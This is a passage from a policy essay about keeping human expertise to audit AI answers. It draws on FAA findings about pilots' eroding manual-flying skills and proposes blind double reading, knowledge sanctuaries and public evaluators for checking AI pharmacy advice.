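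Neither study shows that official encouragement makes pilots practice more. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined this three years after the first warning. Its auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and found that two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but the airline's own managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Only two of the nine analyzed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but it had not determined whether its warning had led them to fly by hand more.

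The auditors found that testing was weak too. An examiner told them that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during evaluations, to reduce the risk of making a mistake. Pilots' accounts of their own flying were no substitute for a proper test. In Michael Gillen's 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, which the Inspector General cites, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet the group averaged 3.2 for takeoffs and 2.4 for holding patterns, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

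Airlines paid even less attention to monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles checking an AI. An earlier official review had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 American airline accidents. Yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening for the remarks pilots are supposed to make aloud.

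The problem seems to have persisted. *ICAO Study* (Massy-Beresford and Broderick) reports that an ICAO working group found many pilots too reliant on automation and poor at basic hand-flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes training consultant Sunjoo Advani's survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents wrote that many airlines still discouraged or prohibited manual practice on passenger flights. Some pilots avoided it because flight-data monitoring might flag any deviation and make them look bad. Less experienced pilots, who had more to learn, practiced less than experienced ones. However, every European airline surveyed said it used both simulators and ordinary flights for practice.

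This small survey of managers can't show how well pilots fly. The airlines that restricted practice may also have had a good reason. Automation has made flying safer, so an hour of flying by hand may add a little risk today in return for skill that a pilot may need years later. A hospital would face the same conflict if its pharmacists advised real patients without AI to keep up their skills.

The aviation record suggests that encouraging practice is a weak way to preserve expertise. A health service that wanted pharmacists to keep their skills would have to schedule the practice, record whether it happened, and test the pharmacists without AI. The tests should cover reasoning as well as routine tasks, since pilots' thinking suffered more than their aircraft handling in Casner's study. The test cases should also be unpredictable. The Inspector General cites NASA research suggesting that the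 responses pilots rehearse in scripted training may not carry over to surprises in real flight. Pharmacists might likewise learn to spot planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

### Blind reading

Pharmacists can practice on real cases without putting patients at risk if they answer each question before seeing the AI's answer. The pharmacist writes down her own answer, then compares it with the AI's. If the answers differ, she looks up the evidence before anyone advises the patient. This also gives the audit a judgement that the AI's wording can't have influenced.

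A second blind reader makes it possible to estimate how many errors both readers missed. If the readers notice errors independently, and every error is equally easy to notice, then:

total errors ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Suppose two readers each find 30 errors, and 9 of them are the same. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 9, or 100 errors. Together the readers found 51, so they missed about 49. This estimate doesn't require an answer key or planted errors, but someone has to confirm that the 51 really are errors.

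The estimate is too low if both readers learned the same falsehoods from the AI. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors repeat falsehoods that both readers believe. Each reader finds 30 of the other 40, and they have 22 or 23 in common. The formula gives a total of about 40, so the readers seem to have caught nearly everything. To prevent this, at least one reader needs to have learned the subject from sources other than the AI.

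Double reading takes somewhat more work than single reading, but it also gives a running estimate of how many errors the checkers miss. Two independent readers who each notice 30% of errors will together notice 51%, so they need about 380 answers instead of 650 to detect the rise from 2% to 5%. Because each answer is read twice, that makes about 760 readings, 110 more than a single reader would need.

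### Stewards and sanctuaries

Marchal and colleagues want governments and private organizations to fund people and collections that could supply this independent knowledge. They call the people epistemic stewards, who include academics, librarians, editors, public-interest journalists and educators, and they call the collections human-vetted knowledge sanctuaries. They argue that future AI systems will depend on the stewards' original and critically examined insights. They set out both ideas in a single paragraph, without giving a budget or a number of posts.

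Not every steward could be a checker. A librarian can keep a pharmacology textbook safe, and a journalist can report that an audit found twice as many errors as last year, but neither can usually tell which answers about warfarin are wrong. A government could fund all the professions on the list and still have too few pharmacologists. It would do better to start by counting how many people could pass a test without AI in each field where errors are dangerous and hard to notice.

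A sanctuary would preserve what experts knew, but not their ability to judge a new case. It may be most useful for training. Students who learned from a collection that no AI had written or edited would be less likely to share the AI's mistakes, and blind double reading requires that independence. If the people updating the collection merely approved changes drafted by an AI, the students would gradually lose it.

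Using the sanctuaries as a reference for what is true could conflict with using them to improve AI. If developers train a model on a sanctuary's contents, the model will probably do well on questions from it, even where the sanctuary is wrong. The curators could publish most of the collection and keep some verified answers secret for testing. They would have to replace those answers regularly, because each test might reveal them to the developers.

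### Public evaluators

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for more public capacity to evaluate AI. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they want Europe to be able to test and regulate AI without depending on the firms that build it or on anyone else outside Europe. This would require more scientific and technical expertise and better testing facilities. They accept that lower-risk uses of AI may advance faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses.

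A permanent public body could solve several of the problems with paying for audits. It could fund checkers whom no single clinic would hire, offer trainees a career, and publish its results for everyone. Europe already has some of the institutions, including the AI Act Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the EU's AI law. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

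But the advisers are mainly concerned with independence from developers, while warranted trust also requires independence from the AI. A publicly funded laboratory that used one company's model to grade another's could still miss errors that both models make. It would need pharmacologists as well as computer scientists, and they would need time to think. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on the statement, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees an AI that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has 40 minutes to review 200 names, or 12 seconds for each. A government could employ all 265 drug checkers, but their audit would be equally meaningless if they had to work at a similar pace.

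### Whether people would believe the checkers

If a checker serves the company she is supposed to check, her clean report looks just like a clean report on a good AI. But outsiders can still find out who pays the checkers, who can dismiss them and who chooses the answers they read. If the answer to any of these questions is the company, people have a reason to doubt the report, even if they don't know pharmacology.

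They can also learn from an audit of the checkers themselves. Readers of the Inspector General's report could see, without knowing how to fly, that the FAA had never found out whether pilots were practicing more. But such a finding doesn't necessarily create pressure to act on it. The FAA agreed to write guidance on pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training, and the Inspector General considered both of the report's recommendations unresolved.

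A second team could reread a random tenth of the answers without seeing the first team's results. If the first team had found one error in 200 answers and the second found eight, anyone could see that something was wrong, but not which team to believe. The teams would have to publish the disputed answers and explain their judgments so that outside experts could assess them.

The small size of the audit makes capture easier. With 265 checkers across 40 specialties, each specialty has six or seven. A company that wanted lenient treatment for its advice on epilepsy would need to influence only those few, perhaps just by being their most likely next employer. A rule against taking such jobs would help, but it would make the posts less attractive. Drawing checkers at random from a larger profession would make them harder to influence, which is another reason to preserve more experts than the audit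 needs.

Even honest findings might not change what people trust. The Alder example assumes that everyone listens to the pharmacist. The users in Kenya and Nigeria who had trouble with unreliable answers were more likely to say they checked them, which is weak evidence that people respond to bad experiences. The survey can't show which came first, and careful users may notice more problems. A published error rate may also influence people less than their own experience, and most people who ask an AI about their medicines will have had good results even if it gets 5% of answers wrong.

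A regulator could act on the findings without persuading each user. For example, the law could require a company to stop its AI from answering questions about blood thinners after an audit found too many errors. People would then rely on the AI less, even if they trusted it as much as before. But the woman on warfarin would still need an answer that evening, and 265 checkers couldn't take a whole country's calls. The regulator could require the company to restore the last version that passed its audit, if the company had kept a copy.
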